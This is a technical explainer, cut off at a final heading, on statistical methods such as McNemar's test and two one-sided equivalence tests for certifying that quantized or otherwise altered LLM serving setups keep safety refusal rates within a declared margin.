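# Certifying that a change in how a language model is served leaves its safety unchanged

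## What changes when a model is served differently, and what has to be shown

A trained large language model is a fixed set of numbers called weights. Serving the model means running those weights on users' requests. A program splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words), scores every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and continues from the longer text. The serving state consists of the choices that the weights don't determine: how many bits represent each number, what format the server uses for its record of earlier tokens, how many requests it handles at once, how it picks tokens, and which software and chips run the model.

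Operators often change the serving state, usually to save memory and money, and tend to say afterwards that the model behaves as it did before. That assurance matters for safety because the safety tests ran under the old serving state and the public gets the new one. A certificate would support the assurance. Here the word means only a statistical claim that, for a given kind of prompt and a given way of scoring, the change lowers the rate of safe responses by no more than a stated amount, with a stated risk of being wrong. It is not legal approval from a regulator, and a model that was unsafe before the change can still receive one.

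### Fewer bits per number

Quantization means storing values in fewer bits. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and quantization usually reduces this to 8 or 4 bits. *KV Cache Quantization*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services, describes the standard method. The software finds the largest absolute value in a block of numbers and chooses a scale that maps it to the largest value the smaller format can hold. It multiplies every number in the block by that scale, clamps any that still fall outside the range, and rounds each to the nearest value the format can represent. Dividing by the scale later restores the original range but not the precision lost in rounding.

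An operator quantizes a model's weights once, before serving starts, so every request runs on the same slightly altered numbers. Quantizing the KV cache rounds numbers computed from each conversation, so the errors differ from one prompt to the next. The cache holds two lists of numbers for each earlier token, the attention keys and values, which the model uses to generate the next token. The server stores them to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with every token and every simultaneous user. AWS calculates that one conversation of 131,000 tokens with the open model GPT-OSS 120B fills 9.66 GB in BF16 and half that at 8 bits.

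The usual 8-bit format for caches is FP8. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, each with one bit for the sign. E4M3 has four bits for the exponent, which sets the range, and three for the mantissa, which sets how closely the representable values are spaced. E5M2 has five and two, which raises the largest value from 448 to 57,344 but spaces the values more coarsely. For example, E4M3 rounds 300 to 288, the closer of its neighbouring values 288 and 320, while E5M2 rounds it to 320 because its neighbouring values are 256 and 320. *Quantized KV cache*, a manual page for the open-source serving program SGLang, recommends E4M3 for caches for its accuracy.

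The name of a format does not fully specify the arithmetic. SGLang gives the limit of E4M3 as 240, not 448, and both limits are in use, 240 on AWS's Trn2 chips and 448 on its Trn3 chips. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalogue of number formats, reports that an input of 1,000, which is too large for E4M3, becomes 448 under one convention and an error value ("not a number") under another. The published standard permits both. "FP8 KV cache" can also mean two different computations. The server may store keys and values in 8 bits and convert them back to BF16 before using them, or it may run the attention calculation in 8 bits too. A claim about "switching to FP8" therefore covers several serving states unless it specifies the chip, the scales and the attention arithmetic.

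### Methods that are lossless on paper

Some serving changes, such as speculative decoding, reorganise the work without changing the mathematics. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Under greedy decoding, where the server always takes the top-scoring token, the server keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one that differs from the large model's choice. When the server picks tokens at random according to their scores, an accept-or-redraw rule keeps the output distribution equal to the large model's. *Speculative Decoding*, from the documentation of vLLM, another open-source serving program, calls the method "theoretically lossless up to the precision limits of hardware numerics".

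Batching means processing several users' requests together, which keeps a graphics chip busy. Prefix caching means reusing the stored keys and values from an earlier request when a new one opens with the same text, typically a long set of standing instructions. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, this reuse "won't change model outputs".

In exact arithmetic, none of these would change a single token. But computers round after each floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines (September 2025), gives a simple example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first rounding, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Models compute every token score from very long sums of this kind.

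The order of addition can change with batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The code splits its sums differently for small and large batches to keep all parts of the chip working. Thinking Machines rejects the popular explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable sequence, because a language model's forward pass gives bit-identical results when the same batch runs twice. Prefix caching can also change the order, since some attention code sums cached tokens separately from fresh ones. vLLM's statement about prefix caching is therefore true mathematically, but the last few bits of the results can differ.

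Differences in the last few bits of a model's calculations usually don't affect its output, because the top token wins by a wide margin. When two candidates nearly tie, a tiny shift can swap them, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines sent one request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". That difference was harmless, but in the reply to a harmful request, the near-tie may be between the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that supposedly lossless changes alone altered 1.3 to 2.8 percent of benchmark scores.

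Thinking Machines got identical answers in all 1,000 runs when it used code that fixes the order of the sums whatever the batch size. In a separate speed test, this code took 42 seconds and the default took 26. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a beta mode of this sort. An operator who runs it can check a change in batch size by comparing outputs token for token, without statistics. That check doesn't work for quantization, because quantization changes the numbers that go into the sums.

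Faulty code is a separate hazard from rounding. *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right* (2025) reports that two public implementations of speculative decoding, both described as lossless, produced corrupted text, such as endlessly repeated tokens, when a batch held more than one request.

### FP8 caches in production

Quantized caches are in ordinary commercial use. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that the company keeps the cache in E4M3, an FP8 format, while Moonshot's large model Kimi K2.6 generates text. This raised the cache's capacity from about 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. The BF16 cache was full at 32 simultaneous requests, while the FP8 cache took 64, with total output 41 percent above the BF16 peak. Cloudflare leaves the cache in BF16 for the initial reading of the prompt, where memory is not the bottleneck. For a second model, GLM 5.2, it uses 8-bit floating-point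 weights to read the prompt and 4-bit integer weights to write the reply, so one request passes through two numerical versions of the same model.

Cloudflare checked the FP8 cache on seven measures and called the results "indistinguishable" from BF16. The scores on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, were 80.29 and 79.29, and the FP8 cache scored 0.77 points higher on a science test. The company gives no confidence intervals and no threshold for calling a difference distinguishable. It also doesn't describe any of the seven measures as a safety test. The public ones cover mathematics, science and general knowledge. The word "safer" in the title refers to a check that stops one customer's request from reading another's cache.

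The engineers who build these features are confident in them, with reservations. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues judge FP8 caches "ready to be the default starting point" for many long-context deployments, a view they reached after repairing a serious fault. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the 8-bit attention code lost precision when computing very long sums. In a test that hides a fact in a text of 128,000 tokens and asks the model to find it, accuracy fell from 91 percent to 13, and the repair raised it to 89. An operator would have typed the same command before and after the repair. A safety test made of one-sentence requests would probably have missed the fault, because it arose only in long contexts.

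### Scoring the same prompts twice

The safety evaluation needed for a certificate sends the model harmful requests, such as one for working instructions to make a nerve agent, and scores the replies. A reply counts as a refusal if it declines to help, and as compliance if it supplies all or a useful part of what was requested. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. It needs separate prompts and a separate table, because a model served in a way that made it decline everything would score perfectly on the harmful requests. The evaluator also needs a rule for garbled text, because a scorer that looks only for harmful content will mark a reply of endlessly repeated tokens as safe.

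In a paired design the evaluator runs the same n prompts under the old and the new serving state and compares the outcomes prompt by prompt. Here are invented results for 100 harmful requests:

| | New state: safe | New state: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old state: safe | 88 | 5 (b) | 93 |
| Old state: unsafe | 2 (c) | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The number of prompts that went from safe to unsafe is b, and the number that went from unsafe to safe is c. Together, these prompts are the discordant pairs. The net difference is (b − c)/n, which is positive when safety falls. Here it is (5 − 2)/100, or 3 percentage points, a fall from 93 percent to 90. The discordance rate is (b + c)/n, the share of prompts whose score changed in either direction, which here is 7 percent.

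Two versions of a model can have similar shares of changed scores but different changes in accuracy. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues compared several quantized versions of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with the original on 25,282 benchmark questions, using the same b and c for right and wrong answers. A version with FP8 weights and activations (the intermediate results of the calculation) changed 8.71 percent of the scores, and accuracy rose by 0.04 points. A version with an FP8 cache and FP8 attention changed 9.03 percent of the scores, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Gains and losses nearly balanced in the first version, while losses outnumbered gains in the second. Even a net difference of zero can hide safety losses, because ten harmful requests that used to fail may now succeed while ten others that used to succeed now fail.

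### Finding no difference, and showing that it is small

A different hundred prompts would have given different counts, and hypothesis testing accounts for that uncertainty. The null hypothesis is the statement that a test tries to reject. In most comparisons, it is that the true net difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. Seven prompts changed in the table. If losses and gains were equally likely, five or more of the seven would be losses in 29 cases out of 128. The p-value is therefore 0.23, well above the customary cut-off of 0.05.

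A 95 percent confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. For the table, it runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 8. With a different set of prompts for each serving state, it would run from a gain of about 5 to a loss of about 11, and avoiding this wider interval is the main reason for pairing. Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when the true difference has a stated value. If the true loss were 3 points and the discordance rate 7 percent, a test on 100 prompts would detect the loss only about three times in ten.

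So the operator in this example could truthfully report "no statistically significant change in safety", even though the same data are compatible with a loss of 8 points, which would more than double the number of harmful requests that get through.

Suppose a second operator runs 10,000 prompts and finds 390 losses and 310 gains. The discordance rate is again 7 percent, and the net loss is 0.8 points. The p-value is about 0.001, so this operator has to report a statistically significant fall in safety. But the confidence interval runs only from 0.3 to 1.3 points. If both operators had declared in advance that a loss of up to 2 points was immaterial, only the second could certify the change, even though the first found "no difference".

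Kübler and colleagues similarly say that a model that barely passes their test for degradation may still be slightly worse. To show that a change is small, an evaluator must start from the opposite null hypothesis, that the loss is at least as large as the declared margin, and reject it. Using too few prompts then prevents certification, whereas in the ordinary test it makes a pass more likely.

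## What McNemar's test shows, and what a non-significant result does not

The usual test for paired results comes from McNemar (1947), *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, which gave formulas for judging the difference between two percentages that come from the same people. Such percentages tend to move together, because someone who finds a question easy the first time usually finds it easy the second time. Safe-response rates measured on the same prompts also tend to move together, which is why pairing narrowed the confidence interval in the earlier example.

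### Only the changed prompts count

If a new serving state leaves the safe-response rate unchanged, losses of safety (safe to unsafe) are as likely as gains (unsafe to safe), because prompts that score the same both times contribute equally to both rates. Given the number of changed prompts, b + c, the number of losses, b, then follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of 1/2, like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The chance of exactly k losses is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of b + c, divided by 2^(b + c).

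In the earlier table of 100 harmful requests, the outcome changed on seven prompts, and five of those changes were losses. Of the 128 equally likely sequences of seven losses and gains, 21 have five losses, 7 have six and 1 has seven. The p-value is therefore 29/128, or 0.23. The calculation doesn't use the 93 prompts whose outcomes stayed the same. With the same five losses and two gains in 10,000 prompts, the p-value would still be 0.23, although the net difference would be 0.03 percentage points instead of 3.

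The p-value depends on the total number of changes as well as the surplus of losses over gains. Five losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.03. Thirty-five losses and 30 gains have the same surplus but give 0.31, because 65 fair coin tosses often come out that uneven.

### Versions of the test

McNemar's statistic uses a normal approximation to the coin-toss distribution. The number of heads in b + c fair tosses has a standard deviation of half the square root of b + c, so (b − c)/√(b + c) roughly follows the standard normal distribution when the null hypothesis is true. Its square, (b − c)²/(b + c), is McNemar's statistic, which the evaluator compares with the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The exact test uses the binomial probabilities directly. In its two-sided form, a surplus of gains also counts as evidence of a difference, which doubles the one-sided p-value.

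| Version | Calculation for five losses and two gains | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square (1947) | 3²/7 = 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Exact, two-sided | 58/128 | 0.45 |
| Mid-p, two-sided | 58/128 − 21/128 | 0.29 |
| Exact, one-sided | 29/128 | 0.23 |

The mid-p version of McNemar's test subtracts the probability of the observed count from the exact two-sided p-value. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends it, based on error rates calculated for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5 percent, the exact test's false alarm rate averaged 2.0 percent and never exceeded 3.7 percent. The mid-p test's rate averaged 3.5 percent and stayed below 5 percent. One of the paper's examples is a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, in which seven developed over-sensitive airways and one recovered from them. The chi-square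 version gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact version gives 0.070, so the result is significant at the 5 percent level only with the chi-square version.

The exact test is nonetheless common in work on language models. It is conservative, which is harmless if the evaluator only wants to avoid false alarms, but an operator who treats every non-significant result as a pass will miss more real losses of safety as a result.

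### Detecting degradation across benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues build their framework on the one-sided exact test. They call the chance that a changed score is a loss the degradation probability, q, and estimate it by b/(b + c). The drop in accuracy equals the discordance rate times (2q − 1), so accuracy has fallen if and only if q is above one half. For Llama-3.1 8B with an FP8 cache and FP8 attention, they counted 1,241 losses (b) and 1,042 gains (c), which gives an estimated q of 0.544. The accuracy drop of 0.79 points has a p-value of 1.69 × 10⁻⁵. Treating the two runs as independent samples would have given a standard error of about 0.44 points instead of the paired 0.19, making the drop look marginal.

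The 25,282 questions in that comparison come from six benchmarks, and the damage was uneven. A set of 5,000 mathematics problems supplied 101 of the 199 net losses, while a test of instruction-following had 23 losses and 23 gains. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways of combining benchmarks:

- The pooled test adds up all the losses and all the gains and treats the questions as one large set.
- The max-drop test calculates (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and takes the largest value. It then simulates fair coin tosses to find how large the largest value gets by chance.
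- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values by adding their logarithms.

In the paper's simulations, the pooled test was best at detecting a small loss spread over every benchmark, and the max-drop test was best when only one benchmark got worse. Fisher's method fell between them. The combined rule flags a model if any of the three p-values is below 5 percent. Its false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 15 percent and was usually lower in the simulations.

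They tried the rule on 17 variants of four models. Some of the pooled results were:

| Model and change | Losses (b) | Gains (c) | Net loss, points | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, second run of the same command | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, FP8 weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, FP8 cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
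| Llama-3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.3 70B, FP8 cache and attention | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, FP8 with scales set at run time | 346 | 306 | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| Mistral Small 24B, 4-bit weights | 1,454 | 1,235 | 0.87 | 0.00001 |

Four of the 17 changes were lossless in theory: a second run, a different serving program, one graphics chip instead of eight, and an older type of chip. None produced a p-value below 0.56 on any of the three tests. By contrast, the 70B model's accuracy fell from 57 percent to 18 percent with 4-bit weights. The same weights did much better under another serving program, so Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM, which is the kind of fault the test is useful for catching.

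Fixed thresholds would have done worse. One rule, which Kübler and colleagues took from earlier work by Dutta and colleagues, ignores accuracy drops of up to 2 points, so it would have missed every quantization loss in the table. A second rule from the same work flags any discordance rate of 5 percent or more. It would have flagged the FP8 weights and activations, even though gains slightly outnumbered losses there.

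One of the alarms looks doubtful. A version of the 8B model with 8-bit weights had a pooled p-value of 0.21, but the max-drop test and Fisher's method both gave about 0.013. The main cause was GPQA, a set of science questions on which this version lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. The 4-bit version, which rounds far more coarsely, had a smaller net loss on the same questions, losing 49 and gaining 42. The researchers ran three tests on each of 17 variants, so the 8-bit result could plausibly be due to chance.

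### A p-value of 0.727

The opposite mistake is to read a high p-value as proof that nothing changed. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) reports an experiment in enough detail to show what goes wrong. The system stores cached keys in 8 bits and cached values in 4 bits, and keeps the 16-bit originals in ordinary system memory. It goes back to the originals when its runtime checks on the attention calculation fail. "Certified" in the title refers to error bounds on single attention steps, and Calver explicitly claims no guarantee about the model's answers.

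To test retrieval, Calver hid ten facts in a long text and counted a trial as a pass only if the model found all ten. With texts of 32,000 tokens, Llama-3.1 8B passed 51 of 100 trials with a 16-bit cache and 49 of the same 100 with the quantized one. Five trials went from pass to fail and three from fail to pass. If both directions were equally likely, the probability that five or more of the eight would go from pass to fail is 93/256. Doubling that for a two-sided test gives the p-value of 0.727 that Calver reports.

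The standard error of the net difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, which here is √7.96/100, or 2.8 points. An equivalence test at the 5 percent level uses a 90 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. This normal-theory (Wald) interval runs from a loss of 6.6 points to a gain of 2.6. It is approximate with only eight changed trials, but it is plainly too wide to support a margin of 5 points. For an operator with a margin of 2 points, the estimated loss of 2 points is already at the limit.

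Calver ran the same experiment at two other lengths:

| Text length, tokens | Losses | Gains | p-value | 90 percent interval for the net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 16 | 16 | 1.000 | 9.3-point gain to 9.3-point loss |
| 32,000 | 5 | 3 | 0.727 | 2.6-point gain to 6.6-point loss |
| 64,000 | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 3.3-point gain to 3.3-point loss |

At 8,000 tokens the p-value is 1, the maximum, and the interval is the widest of the three. Almost a third of the trials changed outcome, and Calver attributes the 16 failures to "noise rather than a systematic certification artefact". Because the changes split evenly, the data show no direction, but a true loss of several points could also produce an even split in 100 trials.

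The same paper reports a loss at that length on another benchmark, RULER, which mixes retrieval with tasks such as tracking the values of variables. Accuracy fell from 90.8 percent to 83.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 11.1 points for the loss. RULER's retrieval tasks were unharmed, but variable tracking fell by 25 points. In a smaller follow-up, storing the cache's values in 16 bits cut the overall loss to 0.4 points, which suggests that the 4-bit values caused it. An operator who had run only the retrieval trials would have gotten a p-value of 1 and missed the damage to other tasks.

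The retrieval trials still rule out very large damage. Without Calver's safeguards, the same low-bit formats cut retrieval at 32,000 tokens to 10 percent, and 100 trials are more than enough to detect a drop that large. The confidence interval shows roughly how large a drop the trials can exclude.

### Why a smaller evaluation passes more easily

With very few changed prompts, the exact test cannot give a significant result. If four prompts change and all four are losses, the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.06. Five losses out of five give 1/32, or 0.03, so a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs at least five changes, and a two-sided test needs six. Suppose a serving change causes 5 losses and 2 gains per 100 prompts, a net increase of 3 successful harmful requests. An evaluator who runs 50 prompts will see fewer than five changes nearly three times in four. The operator can then report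 "no significant difference" even if every change was a loss.

Adding prompts slowly reduces the chance of missing a real loss. By the large-sample formula in Kübler and colleagues' paper, a one-sided test would miss that 3-point loss 80 percent of the time with 50 prompts, 70 percent with 100, 27 percent with 400 and 3 percent with 1,000. The exact test misses it somewhat more often when the numbers are small.

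The same problem occurs in other fields. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) examined a large project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project counted a null result as successfully replicated if neither the original study nor the repeat was statistically significant, and 11 of 15 cases met that criterion. When Pawel and colleagues instead required both studies to show that the effect lay within a generous margin around zero, only 4 of the 15 passed. Most of the studies in the remaining cases were small and inconclusive.

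The objection also concerns which error the test controls. A significance level of 5 percent limits how often an evaluator reports a difference when there is none, but not how often an evaluator reports that safety is unchanged when it has declined. That second rate is the one the public would care about, and it was 70 percent in the example with 100 prompts.

Researchers still read non-significant results as evidence of no effect, despite decades of warnings. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* suggests this is because they often need to show that an effect is negligible, and mainstream tests don't let them. An operator who wants to switch to a cheaper cache has the same need. Kübler and colleagues themselves call an FP8 cache for GPT-OSS 20B "effectively lossless" based on a 0.16-point drop and a p-value of 0.39. In the same experiment, a second run of the unchanged model differed by 0.47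 points, so a loss of 0.16 would have been hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, separates detection from certification and uses a different procedure for certification, two one-sided tests against a declared margin. Singh's plan, fixed before the analysis, said "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence". *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) responds correctly to an unclear result. It compared the behaviour shift in a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B with the shift in a control version on 150 prompts and found a difference of 4.0 points, with an interval from 9.3 points in one direction to 1.3 in the other. The researchers judged that 150 prompts were too few to resolve the difference, so they reran the control on every prompt they had.

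### Using the test as an alarm

McNemar's test is useful for detecting directional change. A rejection is evidence that losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain, though the net loss may be as small as the 0.29 points in the 70B model. The evaluator should therefore publish b, c and n with the p-value, so that a reader can work out the net difference, the discordance rate and the interval. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how reusing cached text alters a model's output, reports the counts because they are more informative than the test statistic when few answers change.

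*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted most of the KV cache of Qwen2.5-3B after the model had read each prompt, keeping the first four tokens and the last 30 percent. On 200 harmful prompts, the refusal rate measured by a keyword scorer fell by 17.5 points (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). A classifier that judged the same replies for harmful content showed no change. The low p-value makes chance a very poor explanation for the drop in refusal phrases, but it doesn't show whether the replies became more dangerous.

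The coin-toss calculation also requires that each prompt count once. Suppose an evaluator runs the 100 prompts ten times under each serving state, gets the same five losses and two gains every time, and enters them as 50 and 20. The p-value drops from 0.23 to 0.0002 with no new information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each prompt's scores under each serving state and use a permutation test. They take the difference between the two averages for every prompt, reverse the sign of each difference at random many times, and count how often the overall drop is at least as large as the real one. *Same Request, Different Answer* used the same mathematics problems in several configurations, so its pooled analysis uses each problem as the unit of analysis.

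Running several tests on one system also requires a correction. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, an 8-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied 2.8 points less often than the original (p = 0.027). This was the only one of four such comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of four p-values by four, raised it to 0.11. The correction guards against false alarms, but the corrected result is no stronger evidence than any other non-significant result that the 8-bit version behaves like the original.

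### Dropping prompts that rarely change

Prompts with the same result before and after the change do not enter McNemar's test, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing prompts whose results are unlikely to change. Removing agreeing prompts leaves the ratio of signal to noise the same, so the evaluator gets the same power with less computing.

To find such prompts, they ran the unmodified Llama-3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with a little randomness in the choice of tokens. They dropped the 5,604 questions on which the score never varied, which leaves 6,428, although the paper reports 6,807. The shorter set kept 1,662 of the 1,864 changes caused by the FP8 cache and 2,116 of the 2,472 caused by 4-bit weights, so it works well for running an alarm with less computation.

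McNemar's test ignores prompts whose outcome doesn't change. This is a problem in a certificate because the margin applies to a rate, which depends on all the prompts in the set. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests produce 50 losses and 30 gains, a net loss of 2 points. If the evaluator removes 500 requests that never change, b, c and the p-value stay the same, but the net loss becomes 4 points. The estimate is then within a 3-point margin on the full set but outside it on the shorter one. An operator who instead adds 9,000 requests that the model always refuses reduces the net loss to 0.2 points, and can satisfy almost any margin this way without making the model safer.

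An evaluator could convert the result back by multiplying it by the share of prompts kept, here one half. That is correct only if none of the removed prompts would have changed, but in Kübler and colleagues' experiment, 202 of the changes under the FP8 cache were among the removed questions. On a safety test, the removed prompts would include the requests that the original model refuses every time. Those are the refusals an operator most needs to keep, so a certificate should be based on the full set of prompts, in the proportions that the operator declared along with the margin.

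## How to affirm equivalence with paired outcomes

Singh certifies using two one-sided tests (TOST), the standard way to affirm equivalence. An operator passes only if the data rule out a difference as large as the declared margin, m. No statistical formula can supply m, because m depends on how much harm an extra unsafe reply does.

### Two tests against a margin

The two null hypotheses in TOST are that the new serving state has lowered the safe-response rate by m or more and that it has raised the rate by m or more. If the test rejects both, the operator can conclude that the true net difference lies between −m and m, and can call the two serving states equivalent within that margin.

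Both tests use the standard error that gave the intervals for Calver's retrieval trials. To derive it, give each prompt a 1 if it went from safe to unsafe, a −1 if it went from unsafe to safe, and a 0 if its score stayed the same. The average of these numbers is the net difference, D = (b − c)/n. The average of their squares is (b + c)/n, because losses and gains both become 1 when squared. The variance is the average square minus the squared average. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

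SE = √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n]

The test against a large loss uses the statistic (m − D)/SE, the distance from the estimate to the margin in standard errors. The test against a large gain uses (D + m)/SE. Each test rejects its null hypothesis at the 5 percent level when its statistic exceeds 1.645, because a standard normal variable exceeds that value 5 percent of the time.

Suppose an operator declares a margin of 2 points, runs 1,000 harmful requests and finds 22 losses and 18 gains. D is 0.4 points and its standard error is 0.632 points. The test against a large loss gives (2 − 0.4)/0.632 = 2.53, with a p-value of 0.006. The test against a large gain gives (0.4 + 2)/0.632 = 3.80, with a p-value below 0.001. The operator rejects both null hypotheses and can affirm equivalence within 2 points. With a margin of 1 point, the first test statistic would be 0.95 (p = 0.17), and the same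 data would not support a claim of equivalence.

A confidence interval leads to the same decision, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls the interval rule and the p-value "a single decision expressed two ways". The result (m − D)/SE is above 1.645 exactly when D + 1.645 × SE is below m, and (D + m)/SE is above 1.645 exactly when D − 1.645 × SE is above −m. These two limits leave out 5 percent on each side, so they form a 90 percent interval. In the example, the interval runs from a gain of 0.64 points to a loss of 1.44, which is inside the 2-point margin.

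Two tests at 5 percent each carry a combined risk of a false certificate of at most 5 percent, not 10. The true difference can't be both a large loss and a large gain, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true, and the evaluator can issue a false certificate only by rejecting that one.

Many papers publish only a 95 percent interval, which is wider than the 90 percent interval TOST requires. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems and published a 95 percent interval from 2.24 points in favour of one version to 1.34 in favour of the other. This interval extends past Singh's margin of 2 points, but the 90 percent interval might not. Singh therefore says that the published interval is not enough to decide whether the two versions are equivalent.

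### From generic drugs to psychology

The procedure became established in drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) compares TOST with the method that many analysts then used. Those analysts tested for a difference and declared the drugs equivalent if the result was not significant and the test had an estimated power of at least 80 percent to detect a difference as large as the margin. An operator who reports "no significant change in safety" and adds that the evaluation had good power is using the same method.

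The power approach can reject equivalence because a study is precise. In one of Schuirmann's examples, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. Under the power approach, the drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because a difference of 10 is then statistically significant. Yet the more precise study leaves much less doubt that the true difference is below 20. TOST gives the opposite results, because the upper limit of its 90 percent interval is 20.9 in the imprecise study, just outside the margin, and 13.6 in the precise one.

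The power approach also fails to keep the risk of a false certificate at 5 percent. Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, calculated how often it would declare two drugs equivalent when their true difference was exactly at the margin. The maximum rate was 6 percent with 12 subjects, and it approaches 20 percent in very large studies.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the procedure to psychologists, who were also reading non-significant results as proof of no effect. He found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant test. In one example, he uses a replication of an experiment on whether exposure to organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The two groups' average judgements differed by 0.03 on a 7-point scale, against an equivalence margin of 0.384, and the two one-sided p-values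 were 0.001 and 0.004. Lakens reports only the larger p-value, because if it is significant, the smaller one must be too.

### Losses only, or both directions

A non-inferiority test only has to rule out a large loss, whereas an equivalence test also has to rule out a large gain. The change passes if D + 1.645 × SE is below m. This suits harmful requests, because a new serving state that refuses more of them has not become less safe. In the example with 22 losses and 18 gains, the non-inferiority test has a p-value of 0.006, and the operator could say that the change lowers the safe-response rate by less than 2 points.

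The two-sided version is better for over-refusal. On harmless requests, a rise in refusals makes the model less useful, while a sharp fall may mean that it has become more likely to comply with any request. Lakens allows a different margin in each direction, so an operator could accept a fall of up to 4 points in the refusal rate on harmless requests but a rise of only 2.

An operator who wants to certify equivalence on both harmful compliance and over-refusal can run each test at the 5 percent level without correcting for multiple tests, provided that certification requires both to pass. If the joint claim is false, at least one null hypothesis is true, and the operator would certify the claim only if the test of that hypothesis wrongly rejected it, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. An operator who tests ten categories of harm and certifies whichever pass does need a correction,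 such as Holm's.

### When no score changes

The Wald interval, D ± 1.645 × SE, works well when many prompts change score but is unreliable when few do. Suppose an operator runs ten harmful requests and every score stays the same. Then b and c are both zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. This interval fits inside any margin, so the test would affirm equivalence even if the operator had run only one prompt.

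Software can also wrongly report that a comparison failed an equivalence test. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026), two comparisons with an observed difference of exactly zero failed a 3-point equivalence test because the Wald interval had collapsed.

The usual error bars on a single model's score have the same fault. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval shrinks to zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In their simulations, 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

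Bootstrapping doesn't solve the problem. A bootstrap randomly draws prompts from the evaluator's data with replacement, recalculates the net difference, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. If no prompt's outcome changed in the original data, none can change in the resamples, so the bootstrap interval also runs from 0 to 0.

A direct probability calculation does work. Let p be the true discordance rate, the share of all such prompts whose score would change. The chance that n independent prompts all keep their scores is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the data at the 5 percent level makes this chance equal to 0.05, which gives:

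p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 100 prompts changes outcome, the upper bound on the discordance rate is 2.95 percent. The net difference can't exceed the discordance rate in either direction, so the operator can rule out a loss or gain of 3 points or more. With ten prompts and no changes, the bound is 26 percent. For most sample sizes, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound.

| Margin | Prompts needed if no score changes |
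|---|---|
| 3 points | 99 |
| 2 points | 149 |
| 1 point | 299 |

These are minimums for the best possible result, so an operator with 50 prompts can't certify a 3-point margin whatever the test results are. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the kind of request the certificate covers. Ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests.

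### An interval for rare changes

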